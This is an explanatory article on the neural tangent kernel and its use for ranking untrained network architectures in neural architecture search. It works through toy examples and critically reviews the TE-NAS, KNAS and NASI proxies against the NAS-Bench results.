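# The neural tangent kernel as a predictor of generalisation and architecture quality

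## What the neural tangent kernel is and what it is asked to predict

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one input changes a neural network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to explain how very wide networks learn. Since 2020 researchers have also used it to judge network designs before training them.

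A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which training changes step by step until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The architecture (how many layers, which operations, how they connect) has to be chosen before training, and the usual way to judge the choice is to train the network fully and test it. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice by having a program pick a design from a defined set of candidates, the search space. Training every candidate to compare them can take a lot of computing time. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that training one small candidate takes about 0.7 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and 4 GPU hours for a reduced version of the larger ImageNet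 collection. At that rate, training all the candidates in a search space of 15,625 on CIFAR-10 alone would take one GPU about fifteen months.

A score from an untrained or barely trained network would save most of the time spent training candidate architectures, provided it ranked them roughly correctly. Researchers call such a score a zero-cost proxy if it needs only an untrained network and, usually, one small batch of data. Several of these proxies are properties of the NTK.

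### From gradients to a kernel matrix

Write f(x) for the network's output on input x, and suppose for now that the output is a single number. The parameter gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the output on x changes as that parameter changes. The NTK of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ affects the output on x. Suppose gradient descent changes the parameters by ε∇f(x′), with ε small, to raise the output on x′. To first order, the output on x then changes by ε K(x, x′). If K(x, x′) is large and positive, the step also raises the output on x substantially. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on that output.

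For a dataset of m inputs, these values form an m-by-m kernel matrix. It is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, because its entries are inner products. A classifier has one output per class, so with k classes the full matrix is km-by-km, and the computation it requires grows quickly with k and m.

The empirical NTK is the kernel computed from a finite network at its current weights. It depends on the random initial weights and changes as the weights change. It is called the initial kernel before training and the after-kernel once training has finished. The infinite-width NTK is the fixed kernel that the empirical NTK approaches as the layers grow wider without bound.

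A toy model with three parameters shows the mechanics. Its output is θ₁ + θ₂ on one training input and θ₁ + θ₃ on another, so the two outputs share one parameter and each also depends on one that the other does not. The gradients are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the kernel matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, -1), with eigenvalue 1.

### Why eigenvalues set the speed of learning

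The theory is exact for a linearised network, the first-order approximation of a network around given weights θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This function is linear in the parameters, though usually not in the input. Its gradients never change, so its kernel never changes either.

Train it on the squared loss, ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², where yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ, and write r for the list of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Gradient descent in very small steps moves the parameters according to

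dθ/dt = − Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)

By the chain rule, the output on training input xᵢ changes at the rate ∇f(xᵢ) · dθ/dt, which equals − Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ. The labels are constant, so the errors change at the same rate:

dr/dt = − K r

Up to here the argument holds for any differentiable network, with K as the empirical kernel at that moment. The next step needs K to stand still. Since K is symmetric, one can write the errors as a sum of its eigenvectors, with coefficients cᵢ. Each coefficient then has an equation to itself, dcᵢ/dt = − λᵢ cᵢ, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue, and the solution is

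cᵢ(t) = e^(−λᵢt) cᵢ(0)

So the error along each eigenvector shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue, and none of them interferes with the others.

When the toy model's outputs start at zero, the error shrinks as e^(−3t) with labels (1, 1) and as e^(−t), a third of the rate, with labels (1, −1). Reducing the error to one per cent takes about 1.5 units of time with the equal labels and 4.6 with the opposite ones. With equal labels, both inputs push the shared parameter θ₁ in the same direction, so each change to it reduces the error on both. With opposite labels, the two pushes cancel, and only the private parameters can reduce the error. Labels (1, 0) are an equal mixture of the two patterns. The network learns the (1, 1) part faster, so the output on the second input rises to about 0.19 before falling back to its correct value of 0.

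Real training takes steps of finite size η, the learning rate, and each step multiplies the error along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. If η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the error along the corresponding eigenvector grows and training diverges. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits how fast the error can shrink along the other eigenvectors. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses a somewhat stricter cap on η in its proofs, 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues. In the toy model, with eigenvalues 3 and 1, that cap is 0.5, and at that rate both errors halve in size at every step. If the eigenvalues were 3 and 0.01, no stable learning rate could shrink the slower error by more than 0.7 per cent per step. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest is called the condition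 number, and it is 3 in the toy model and 300 in the second example.

Jacot and colleagues found leading kernel eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 for a network 10,000 units wide on 512 handwritten digits. Such a network learns its fastest pattern, nearly the same output for every digit, about forty times as fast as the next. They saw this spread as a reason to stop training early, since the patterns learned slowly are typically noisier.

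The end point of training has a closed form too. Every step adds some multiple of the training inputs' gradients to the parameters, so the total change must be a weighted sum Σⱼ aⱼ ∇f(xⱼ). Fitting the labels exactly requires K a = y − f₀, where f₀ lists the starting outputs on the training inputs. If K is invertible, this fixes the weights a, and the output on any new input x ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) aⱼ, with a = K⁻¹(y − f₀)

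This is kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training input. Suppose a third input in the toy model has output θ₁, so its kernel value with each training input is 1. The model's output for this input is 2/3 after training on labels (1, 1) and 0 after training on (1, -1).

### When the kernel stands still

In a real network the gradients depend on the weights, and training changes the weights, so there has to be some reason for the kernel to stay put. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey, give the simplest case in which one exists: a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single number as input,

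f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢx)

where φ is the nonlinearity and all the weights aᵢ and wᵢ start as independent standard Gaussian draws. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ φ(wᵢx) φ(wᵢx′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢx) φ′(wᵢx′) x x′ ]

The kernel is an average over the n units, so by the law of large numbers it is nearly the same in a wide network whatever the random initialisation. The factor 1/√n also shrinks every gradient, so each weight moves by only order 1/√n and the average hardly changes during training. The output can still change enough to fit the labels because many small weight changes add up.

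Jacot and colleagues proved that the empirical NTK of a randomly initialised, fully connected network of any depth converges in probability to a fixed kernel as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. This kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In the same limit, the empirical NTK stays equal to this kernel throughout any finite period of training. Training an infinitely wide network with the squared loss is therefore kernel regression with the infinite-width NTK, apart from a random term from the initial weights.

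The assumptions are fairly demanding. The initial weights are independent Gaussians, each layer is scaled by 1/√width, the widths go to infinity one layer after another, and gradient descent runs in continuous time on a fixed, finite dataset. The nonlinearity must have a bounded slope, and the result about training also requires a bounded second derivative. ReLU, max(0, x), fails that last condition because it has a kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness condition made the proof easier but wasn't really necessary, and they used ReLU in their experiments. Later work by Greg Yang, which Golikov and colleagues summarise, extends the convergence to a very wide class of architectures, including residual networks and transformers.

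Lee and colleagues showed that, with the squared loss and a learning rate under their cap, the gap between a finite network of width n and its linearised version stays of order 1/√n throughout training. They also trained a residual network (a convolutional design with shortcut connections) with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10, and it followed its linearised version closely. But the network was unusually wide, and across their experiments the gap grew with dataset size. They also found that the network's own initial kernel, the empirical kernel, predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did, which is a reason to prefer the empirical kernel when judging a particular finite design.

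The scaling matters when comparing kernels across architectures. Golikov and colleagues show that without the 1/√n factor, which most practical code leaves out, the initial kernel grows in proportion to the width. The raw size of an empirical kernel therefore depends on the width and the scaling convention as well as the architecture. The condition number does not change when the whole kernel is multiplied by a constant.

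Networks of ordinary width often change their internal representations during training, which is called feature learning. Their kernels change too, and a fixed kernel does not capture feature learning.

### Speed, error and order

Researchers have used the kernel to predict at least three easily confused things: how fast a network trains, how large its test error will be, and how it will rank against other networks.

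Of the kernel's predictions, training speed follows most directly from the mathematics. Each eigenvalue gives the rate at which the network learns one pattern of labels, and the actual labels determine which rates matter. Kernel-label alignment is the extent to which the labels lie along the leading eigenvectors. In the toy model, labels (1, 1) have perfect alignment and labels (1, -1) have none.

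Predicting test error, the error on inputs that the network did not train on, requires more than the kernel matrix on the training inputs. In the toy model with training labels (1, 1), the final output on the third input is 2/3. If the true value there is 1, the squared error is 1/9; if it is 0, the squared error is 4/9. The kernel matrix on the training inputs and the speed of training are the same in both cases. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, also distinguishes whether training fits the data from which of the many fitting functions it reaches, and notes that statements about test error require additional assumptions. A proxy based on training speed therefore relies on the empirical assumption that designs which train easily also tend to generalise well. That may be true within a given search space, but it does not follow from the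 equations above.

Ranking networks is easier than estimating their test error in that a score can be wrong about every network's error and still put the networks in the right order. It is harder when the networks perform similarly. In one widely used search space, the best design reaches 94.37 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a standard residual design reaches 93.97 per cent. Even a very good estimate of test accuracy, correct to within one percentage point, would be too imprecise to choose between them.

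### How to grade a ranking

The usual grade is a rank correlation, a number between -1 (exactly reversed) and 1 (identical order). Kendall's tau looks at every pair of designs. It is the number of pairs that the score and the true accuracy put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the score gets 80 per cent of pairs right. Spearman's rho works from positions in the list instead. With n designs and no ties, it is

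ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a design's two positions.

If the true order of four designs is A, B, C, D, a score that ranks them B, A, C, D has one of the six pairs wrong, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and rho is 0.8. A score that ranks them D, A, B, C has three pairs wrong, so tau is 0. Rho is -0.2 because it squares the differences in rank, which gives extra weight to the large misplacement of D. On the same data, rho is usually further from zero than tau, so a rho in one paper and a tau in another are not directly comparable.

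Both coefficients give no extra weight to the top of the list, which is the part that matters most to someone searching for an architecture. A score can have a high correlation because it separates broken designs from working ones, and still not help in choosing among the good ones.

### Benchmarks of trained candidates

Computing a rank correlation requires the true accuracies, so someone has to train every candidate design once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, defines a NAS benchmark as a search space, a dataset with a fixed training-test split, and a single training procedure for every design. A tabular benchmark also includes precomputed results for every design in the space, so researchers can look up a design's accuracy instead of training it.

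Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built the earliest of these, *NAS-Bench-101*. Its designs differ only in the cell, a small module that the network repeats. A cell is a graph with at most seven nodes and nine connections, and each inner node is one of three operations, which gives about 423,000 distinct designs. They trained each design on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths, from 4 to 108 passes through the data. This produced more than five million trained models and took over 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. Most of the designs ended above 90 per cent accuracy, and the best averaged 94.32 per cent. Eleven others were within two standard errors of the best, so a proxy that ranks them in a different order is not clearly wrong.

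*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) is smaller and covers more datasets. Its cells have six connections with five possible operations on each, including "no connection", which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) counts only 6,466 of these as structurally distinct, so a correlation over the full list includes many designs more than once. Dong and Yang trained the candidates for 200 passes on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) and on ImageNet-16-120, which has 120 classes at 16 by 16 pixels. The designs ranked in broadly similar order on all three. Among the top designs alone, however, the correlations between validation and test accuracies fell dramatically even though the networks were fully trained, and an untrained network can hardly be expected to predict better there. Random search reached 93.70 per cent on CIFAR-10 on average and the best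 design reached 94.37, so a better search method could improve accuracy only slightly.

Both benchmarks were still used as test problems in 2025, for example in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*, a paper on optimisation methods. They are convenient, but they consist of small convolutional networks for small images, so they are a rather narrow test of a proxy.

The collection known as NDS, for network design spaces, comes from *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* by Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), who wanted to compare whole families of networks rather than find the single best one. They trained 25,000 randomly sampled designs from each of four spaces on CIFAR-10. Depth and width vary in these spaces, which makes them a useful complement to the two cell-based benchmarks. The researchers also studied the spaces behind several earlier NAS methods.

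Radosavovic and colleagues warn mainly that model size can distort comparisons between spaces. Two of the four spaces contained the same kind of network and differed only in the permitted ranges of settings, yet one looked clearly better, largely because it held more large models. Most of the gap disappeared once they controlled for the number of parameters or arithmetic operations. Ying and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rises with parameter count in NAS-Bench-101, although their best cell was not the most computationally demanding. A proxy could therefore achieve a respectable rank correlation on any of these benchmarks just by tracking network size.

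## Ranking untrained networks by how evenly they can learn

The lower the condition number of a network's kernel, the more evenly the network learns different patterns of labels. Computing this number requires no training. In 2021, the search method TE-NAS used it for half of its score and chose a network for ImageNet in four hours on one graphics card.

The case for the score rests on two hypotheses, which Golikov and colleagues set out in their survey. The first is that a network's performance correlates with its trainability, and the second is that its trainability correlates with its condition number. A derivation supports the second, but the first is an empirical claim, and most of the disagreement is about it.

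### From the learning rate to the condition number

The learning rate has to stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, so set it to c/λ_max, with c somewhat below 2. Each step then multiplies the error along the slowest eigenvector by

1 − c λ_min/λ_max = 1 − c/κ

where κ is the condition number. After t steps, roughly e^(−ct/κ) of that error remains. With c = 1, cutting it to a tenth takes about 2.3κ steps, which is 230 steps if κ is 100 and 23,000 if κ is 10,000. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, made this argument, and TE-NAS took it from them. A network learns its slowest direction at a rate proportional to 1/κ, so it becomes untrainable if κ grows without bound.

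Xiao and colleagues also tested it on very deep networks, where the variance of the initial weights determines how the kernel changes with depth. If the variance is low, the signals from different inputs grow more alike from layer to layer. All the entries of the kernel matrix then approach a single value, and κ grows exponentially with depth. They trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 400 combinations of weight variance and depth. When the variance was low, training began to fail at about the depth the theory predicted.

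The derivation assumes that each network trains at its own best learning rate, but Dong and Yang trained every design in NAS-Bench-201 with the same procedure. At a shared learning rate η, the slowest error shrinks at the rate ηλ_min, so λ_max matters only if it is large enough to make training unstable. The score also depends on just two eigenvalues, and the smallest may belong to a pattern that the labels hardly contain. *MONAS* (2024), a search method for networks on microcontrollers, replaced the smallest eigenvalue with the third smallest because that gave the best average rank correlation in its experiments.

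### How TE-NAS works

A network can train easily and still be too simple for its task. In *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, Chen, Gong and Wang (2021) therefore combined the condition number, which measures trainability, with a measure of expressivity, the complexity of the functions a network can represent.

They computed κ from the empirical NTK on one batch of 32 training images, and repeated the calculation for three random draws of the initial weights. Across NAS-Bench-201, Kendall's tau between κ and test accuracy was −0.42, so networks with a lower κ tended to be more accurate. Ignoring ties, this means that κ ranks about 71 per cent of pairs of networks correctly.

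Their measure of expressivity is the number of linear regions. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and a linear function on the other, so a network of these units divides its input space into regions and is a linear function plus a constant within each one. A network with more regions can change slope in more places. For example, with a single input x, the two units max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1) create three regions. Both units output zero when x is below 0, only the first is positive between 0 and 1, and both are positive above 1.

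A realistic network has too many linear regions to list, so Chen and colleagues passed 5,000 images through each network and counted the distinct on-off patterns across all its ReLU units. This count can't exceed 5,000, however many regions the network has. Kendall's tau between the count and test accuracy was 0.5, a somewhat stronger correlation than the condition number's.

Different designs do well on the two scores. The top tenth by either score contains many 3×3 convolutions. But the designs with many regions also have many 1×1 convolutions, while those with a low κ have many skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged. Since the scores have very different and unpredictable ranges, TE-NAS adds each design's two ranks instead of the scores themselves. Equal weights worked best among those Chen and colleagues tried.

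TE-NAS starts from a large network that contains every option at once, which in NAS-Bench-201 means five operations side by side on each of six connections. The program removes one operation, recomputes both scores, puts the operation back and goes on to the next. An operation is a good candidate for deletion if removing it lowers κ or eliminates few linear regions. The program ranks all the operations on both counts, adds the two ranks, and deletes the least valuable operation on each connection. It repeats the procedure on the smaller network until each connection has one operation left. In NAS-Bench-201 that takes four rounds and 30 + 24 + 18 + 12 = 84 trial removals, instead of scoring all 15,625 designs individually.

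The full network starts with many regions and a very high κ. During the search, κ drops quickly and then levels off, and the later rounds mostly preserve the number of regions.

The reported correlations describe finished designs, whereas the search relies on changes in the scores of a much larger network. When members of the same group later used the two scores to guide a reinforcement-learning search without pruning, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 69.89 per cent, compared with 71.24 per cent with pruning. So some of TE-NAS's success probably comes from the pruning.

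### What the searches found

The table gives test accuracies on NAS-Bench-201 in per cent. The TE-NAS figures are averages over four runs. GDAS is an earlier search method that trains a shared network by gradient descent, and the ResNet is a standard hand-designed residual network.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 | Search cost (GPU seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 | – |
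| Plain ResNet | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 | none |
| TE-NAS | 93.9 | 71.24 | 42.38 | 1,558 |
| GDAS | 93.61 | 70.70 | 41.84 | 28,926 |

TE-NAS beat GDAS on all three datasets in 26 minutes, about a nineteenth of the time GDAS took, which was an advance in search time in 2021. Its accuracies are less impressive. The plain ResNet, which required no search, beat TE-NAS on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-100, TE-NAS led the ResNet by 0.38 points, less than the standard deviation across its own runs (0.56). Random search had reached 93.70 per cent on CIFAR-10.

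The condition number also contributed less than the region count. Pruning by κ alone gave 69.25 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is below the ResNet's, and pruning by the number of linear regions alone gave 70.48 per cent. Only pruning by both exceeded 71 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also searched the much larger space introduced with DARTS, a gradient-based method from 2018. This space had no table of results to look up, so they trained the chosen networks fully. On CIFAR-10, TE-NAS reached a test error of 2.63 per cent after a search of 0.05 GPU days, a little over an hour. DARTS had reached 2.76 per cent in one GPU day, and P-DARTS, a successor, had reached 2.50 per cent in 0.3 GPU days. On ImageNet, a four-hour TE-NAS search led to a top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong) of 24.5 per cent. The error was 26.2 per cent when the design was found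 on CIFAR-10 and transferred to ImageNet. PC-DARTS reached 24.2 per cent on ImageNet, but its search took 3.8 GPU days. TE-NAS therefore found networks close to the best of the time in this space with a small fraction of the computation.

The extended study, *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2021), reported a stronger correlation for the condition number on NAS-Bench-201, with a tau of −0.59. It also added a third score, the error of kernel regression on held-out images, using only the last layer's part of the kernel. Unlike the first two, this score requires labels. With it, TE-NAS reached 93.94, 71.44 and 44.11 per cent on the three datasets, though the search took about twice as long. The largest gain was on ImageNet-16-120, where the original version had fallen short of the ResNet.

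The researchers then used the three scores to guide other search methods, in place of the accuracy after very brief training. On NAS-Bench-101, the accuracy of a reinforcement-learning search rose from 93.80 to 94.11 per cent, close to the 94.32 per cent of the best design in the benchmark, and the search time fell from 2.77 GPU hours to 0.24. In an ablation on CIFAR-100 with the same kind of search, using the condition number alone gave 69.27 per cent, compared with 68.4 per cent when using accuracy after one pass of training. The gain in consistency was more striking, with the standard deviation across runs falling from 5.93 points to 0.73.

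In the DARTS space, the three scores reduced the ImageNet error of all three of these other methods, in one case from 31.2 to 23.7 per cent. But the networks they found were also much larger, with the parameter count rising from 3.4 to 6.1 million in that case and by nearly half in the other two. We therefore can't tell from these comparisons whether the scores favour better designs or just bigger networks.

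In *Auto-scaling Vision Transformers without Training*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied the condition number to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so the researchers replaced the region count with length distortion, which they measured by moving an input around a circle and finding the length of the curve the output traced. Across 87 fully trained designs, length distortion had a tau of 0.49 with accuracy. Their program used length distortion and κ to choose a small design and then enlarge it step by step, which took 12 GPU hours in total. The largest version reached 83.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, matching the best hand-designed transformer of similar size in their comparison.

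The part of the gain due to the scores looks smaller in the controls. The small design reached 61.7 per cent, and the best of the 87 random ones reached 61.4. Enlarging the chosen design at random gave results 0.3 to 0.7 points lower. None of these comparisons isolates the condition number's contribution.

### Does fast training mean low test error?

The condition number κ does not depend on the labels. Shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10 at random would leave every design's κ unchanged, yet none could be expected to beat 10 per cent accuracy on the test images. So κ can't be an estimate of test error. As a measure of speed, it describes only the worst case. In the toy model, κ is 3 for any labels, but the network fits labels (1, 1) three times as fast as (1, −1).

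Ignoring the labels matters less than it might seem when ranking designs on one fixed dataset, because a design that fits arbitrary labels quickly may also tend to do well on the real ones. *Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels* (2021) tested this idea directly by training a shared network on random labels and picking the part of it that converged fastest. The extended TE-NAS study lists the results as 93.45, 70.71 and 43.70 per cent on the three NAS-Bench-201 datasets, close to the plain ResNet on each. A search can evidently find decent designs without true labels, at least in this space.

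A more serious objection comes from the paper that supplied the argument for κ. If the initial weights have high variance, each input's kernel value with itself grows exponentially with depth, while the values between different inputs stay bounded. The kernel matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix and κ approaches 1, which is perfect conditioning. But the network then treats all inputs as unrelated. It can memorise any training set, but its predicted output for a new image shrinks to zero because the image has almost no kernel similarity to the training images. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, every network deep in the high-variance regime reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was around 10 per cent, the level of guessing. They concluded that good conditioning "seems necessarily to lead to poor generalization performance" in very deep, wide networks.

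That conclusion does not apply directly to TE-NAS, because its networks are of moderate depth and start from the usual initialisation for ReLU networks. This initialisation places a plain deep network on the boundary between the two regimes, where κ settles at a moderate value and test performance declines only slowly with depth. However, the result does rule out a general law that a lower condition number means a lower test error.

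In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) found that popular search methods tend to choose wide, shallow cells, in which most nodes connect directly to the input. When they compared these cells with randomly rewired versions, the wide, shallow ones converged fastest, but for most of the popular cells, some of the slower variants ended with higher test accuracy. They then rewired five well-known cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. Test error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but rose for four of them on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. Most of the changes were well under one percentage point, so the extra width did little harm but didn't reliably help.

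Chen, Gong and Wang sampled 20,000 designs from the DARTS space and found that wide, shallow cells did best on both of their scores, one of which is the condition number. Their method, TE-NAS, therefore tends to select the kind of cell that Shu and colleagues found to be fast to train but not reliably better.

In an appendix to the TE-NAS paper, Chen and colleagues accept the logical point. Their two scores concern how well a network can fit its training set, and "do not directly indicate its generalization gap (or test set accuracy)". They explain the good results by a property of the benchmark: in NAS-Bench-201, designs with high training accuracy also have high test accuracy. They suggest that the people who built the standard search spaces may have implicitly excluded designs that overfit badly. This seems the right explanation, and it makes the score's validity depend on the search space.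 Where many candidates can fit the training data and differ mainly in how well they generalise, the argument gives no reason to expect κ to rank them. (Later sections cover tests in other search spaces.)

### Removing the designs that cannot train

Defenders of the score can reply that a network has to fit its training data before it can generalise. A search space contains many designs that train badly, and a search has to remove them first. In the extended study's example from NAS-Bench-201, the "no connection" option interrupts the flow of signals and gradients, so the design scores badly on trainability and expressivity and has poor test accuracy. Replacing that option with a skip connection or a 1×1 convolution improves the weak scores and the accuracy.

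Completely broken designs are too rare to explain the whole correlation. Counting the possible wirings shows that only 341 of the 15,625 designs have no path from the cell's input to its output. They appear in about 4 per cent of all pairs of designs, so a score that only identified them would have a tau of about 0.04 in size, compared with the observed 0.42. The condition number must also distinguish better from worse designs among those that do train, though the overall correlation is not enough to tell whether it does so among the best ones.

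*Deep Architecture Connectivity Matters for Its Convergence* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) makes a modest version of the claim. It studies how a cell's wiring affects the smallest eigenvalue of a related kernel, built from a wide network's outputs instead of its gradients. It uses only the smallest eigenvalue because the benchmarks train all designs at the same learning rate. The theory bounded the convergence speed of three small networks with equal numbers of trainable layers, and the networks converged in the predicted order. On CIFAR-10, though, the slowest network had slightly overtaken the second fastest by the end of training.

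From this analysis they derived two quantities. Effective depth is the average number of trainable layers on a path through the cell, and effective width is the number of paths with at least one trainable layer, divided by the effective depth. Designs with extreme values of either did badly in NAS-Bench-201 and among nearly 25,000 networks from five other spaces. The researchers say the method is a coarse filter for bad designs and does not identify the best ones.

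They then added the filter to TE-NAS, skipping any design outside the middle half of the range on either quantity. The search on NAS-Bench-201 took 31 per cent less time. Accuracy rose from 42.38 to 44.38 per cent on ImageNet-16-120, stayed level on CIFAR-100 and fell from 93.9 to 93.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. The filter needs only the wiring diagram, not images, gradients or the kernel. If the condition number is mainly useful for removing designs that train badly, a rule that needs much less computation can remove at least some of them.

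## Ranking untrained networks by the size of the kernel

Another group of scores measures the kernel's overall size, which the condition number ignores. With a larger kernel, each training step changes the outputs more, so at a given learning rate the network should fit its training data sooner. The search methods KNAS and NASI, both from 2021, score designs by kernel size, and HNAS, from 2022, combines size with the condition number.

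### Three measures of size

For a network with one output and m training inputs, the three measures are

mean entry = (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Frobenius norm = √( Σᵢⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)² ) = √( Σᵢ λᵢ² )

trace norm = Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = Σᵢ λᵢ

The toy model's kernel matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so its mean entry is 1.5, its Frobenius norm is √10, or about 3.16, and its trace norm is 4.

The mean entry takes much less computation than the formula suggests. Each entry is an inner product of two gradients, and a sum of inner products over all pairs is the inner product of the sums:

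(1/m²) Σᵢⱼ ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ) = ‖ (1/m) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ‖²

The mean entry of the kernel matrix is the squared length of the average gradient. In the toy model, the average gradient is (1, ½, ½), and its squared length is 1.5. A program can compute the mean entry by differentiating the average output once, without the kernel matrix or the individual gradients.

The same identity shows a weakness, because a large average gradient means that the network can quickly shift all its outputs in the same direction, which is of little use to a classifier. Suppose the second input in the toy model had the same gradient as the first, (1, 1, 0). Every entry of the kernel would then be 2, so the mean entry would rise to 2 and the Frobenius norm to 4, while the trace norm would stay at 4. But the smallest eigenvalue would be 0, and the network could never learn the labels (1, −1), because every step would change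 both outputs equally.

### KNAS and the mean entry

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *KNAS*, begin with the speed of training. They show that the squared error at time t is at most e^(−λ_min t) times its starting value, so a larger smallest eigenvalue guarantees faster learning. They then point out that

λ_min ≤ ‖K‖_F

where ‖K‖_F is the Frobenius norm, and conclude that a higher norm is desirable. In practice they compute the mean entry instead.

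The inequality bounds the smallest eigenvalue only from above, so a large norm allows fast learning but does not ensure it. For example, a kernel with eigenvalues 100 and 0.001 has a Frobenius norm of almost exactly 100, but the error along its slow eigenvector takes about 4,600 units of time to fall to one per cent of its initial value. A kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 1 has a norm of only 1.41 and reduces both errors to one per cent in 4.6 units. The norm ranks the first network far above the second, although the first takes a thousand times as long to fit an arbitrary set of labels. A smaller learning rate can't help the first network, and a larger one soon makes it diverge. Its large kernel is an advantage only if the labels lie mostly along the fast eigenvector, which the score can't reflect because it doesn't use the labels.

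The case for KNAS is therefore mainly empirical. On 200 designs from NAS-Bench-201, Xu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.56 between the score and validation accuracy on CIFAR-100. The score's correlation with negative training loss was 0.53, so it predicted accuracy about as well as it predicted the training speed that motivated it.

Their program simplifies the score further. It samples 50 parameters from each layer, multiplies their gradients on one half of the examples by those on the other half, and averages the results. This gives every layer the same weight, however many parameters it has. The exact mean entry sums the contributions of all the parameters, so it tends to be larger for larger networks.

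KNAS still requires some training. The program draws 100 random designs, keeps the 20 or 40 with the highest scores, trains each for 20 passes through the data and picks the one with the best validation accuracy. When it keeps 40, it uses the score only to discard the lowest-scoring 60 per cent.

The reported speed-up over random search, which trains all 100 designs fully, is 50-fold with 20 finalists and 25-fold with 40. Most of it comes from shorter training. Full training in NAS-Bench-201 takes 200 passes, so stopping after 20 would make random search ten times faster without using the kernel. The remaining factor of 5 or 2.5 comes from using the score to cut the number of designs trained. The comparison lacks a useful control that trains 20 or 40 randomly chosen designs for 20 passes.

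Xu and colleagues also used the method to choose among ways of adding skip connections to RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, for text classification. Accuracy rose from 92.08 to 93.32 per cent in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 83.51 to 83.75 per cent in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The search trained two finalists on one task and five on the other, so again the selection was only partly based on the score.

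### NASI and the trace norm

Shu, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *NASI*, derive their score from the exact loss of a linearised network. After t steps, the squared error along each eigenvector has shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t). They replace the amount of label along each eigenvector with the largest amount possible. They also drop the exponent, which can only make the expression larger, because every factor lies between 0 and 1. For m inputs, k classes and at least one step of training, this gives

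loss ≤ m k² (1 − η λ̄) + a term that vanishes as the width grows

where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue, or the trace norm divided by mk. At a fixed learning rate, a larger trace norm lowers the bound.

The bound is very loose. It is the same after one step as after a million, and it no longer depends on how the eigenvalues are distributed. The theorem also assumes that outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed k even without the bound. The bound improves on that limit only if the average eigenvalue is within a fraction 1/(mk) of the largest. With 64 images and ten classes, that fraction is 0.16 per cent, but real kernels have very uneven eigenvalues. The derivation suggests a score but doesn't establish that it measures training loss.

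Shu and colleagues don't recommend simply making the trace as large as possible. Their theorem requires a learning rate below 1/λ_max, and from this they derive an upper limit on the trace, mk/η. This limit concerns the average eigenvalue, so a design can respect it and still have a largest eigenvalue that makes training diverge. In practice they treat the limit, ν, as a setting to choose. One option is to set it to the average score of 50 random designs. The search then maximises

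T − μ max(0, T − ν)

where T is the approximate trace norm. With μ = 2, their setting for the large DARTS space, the reward falls once T passes ν, so the search aims for a kernel of a particular size.

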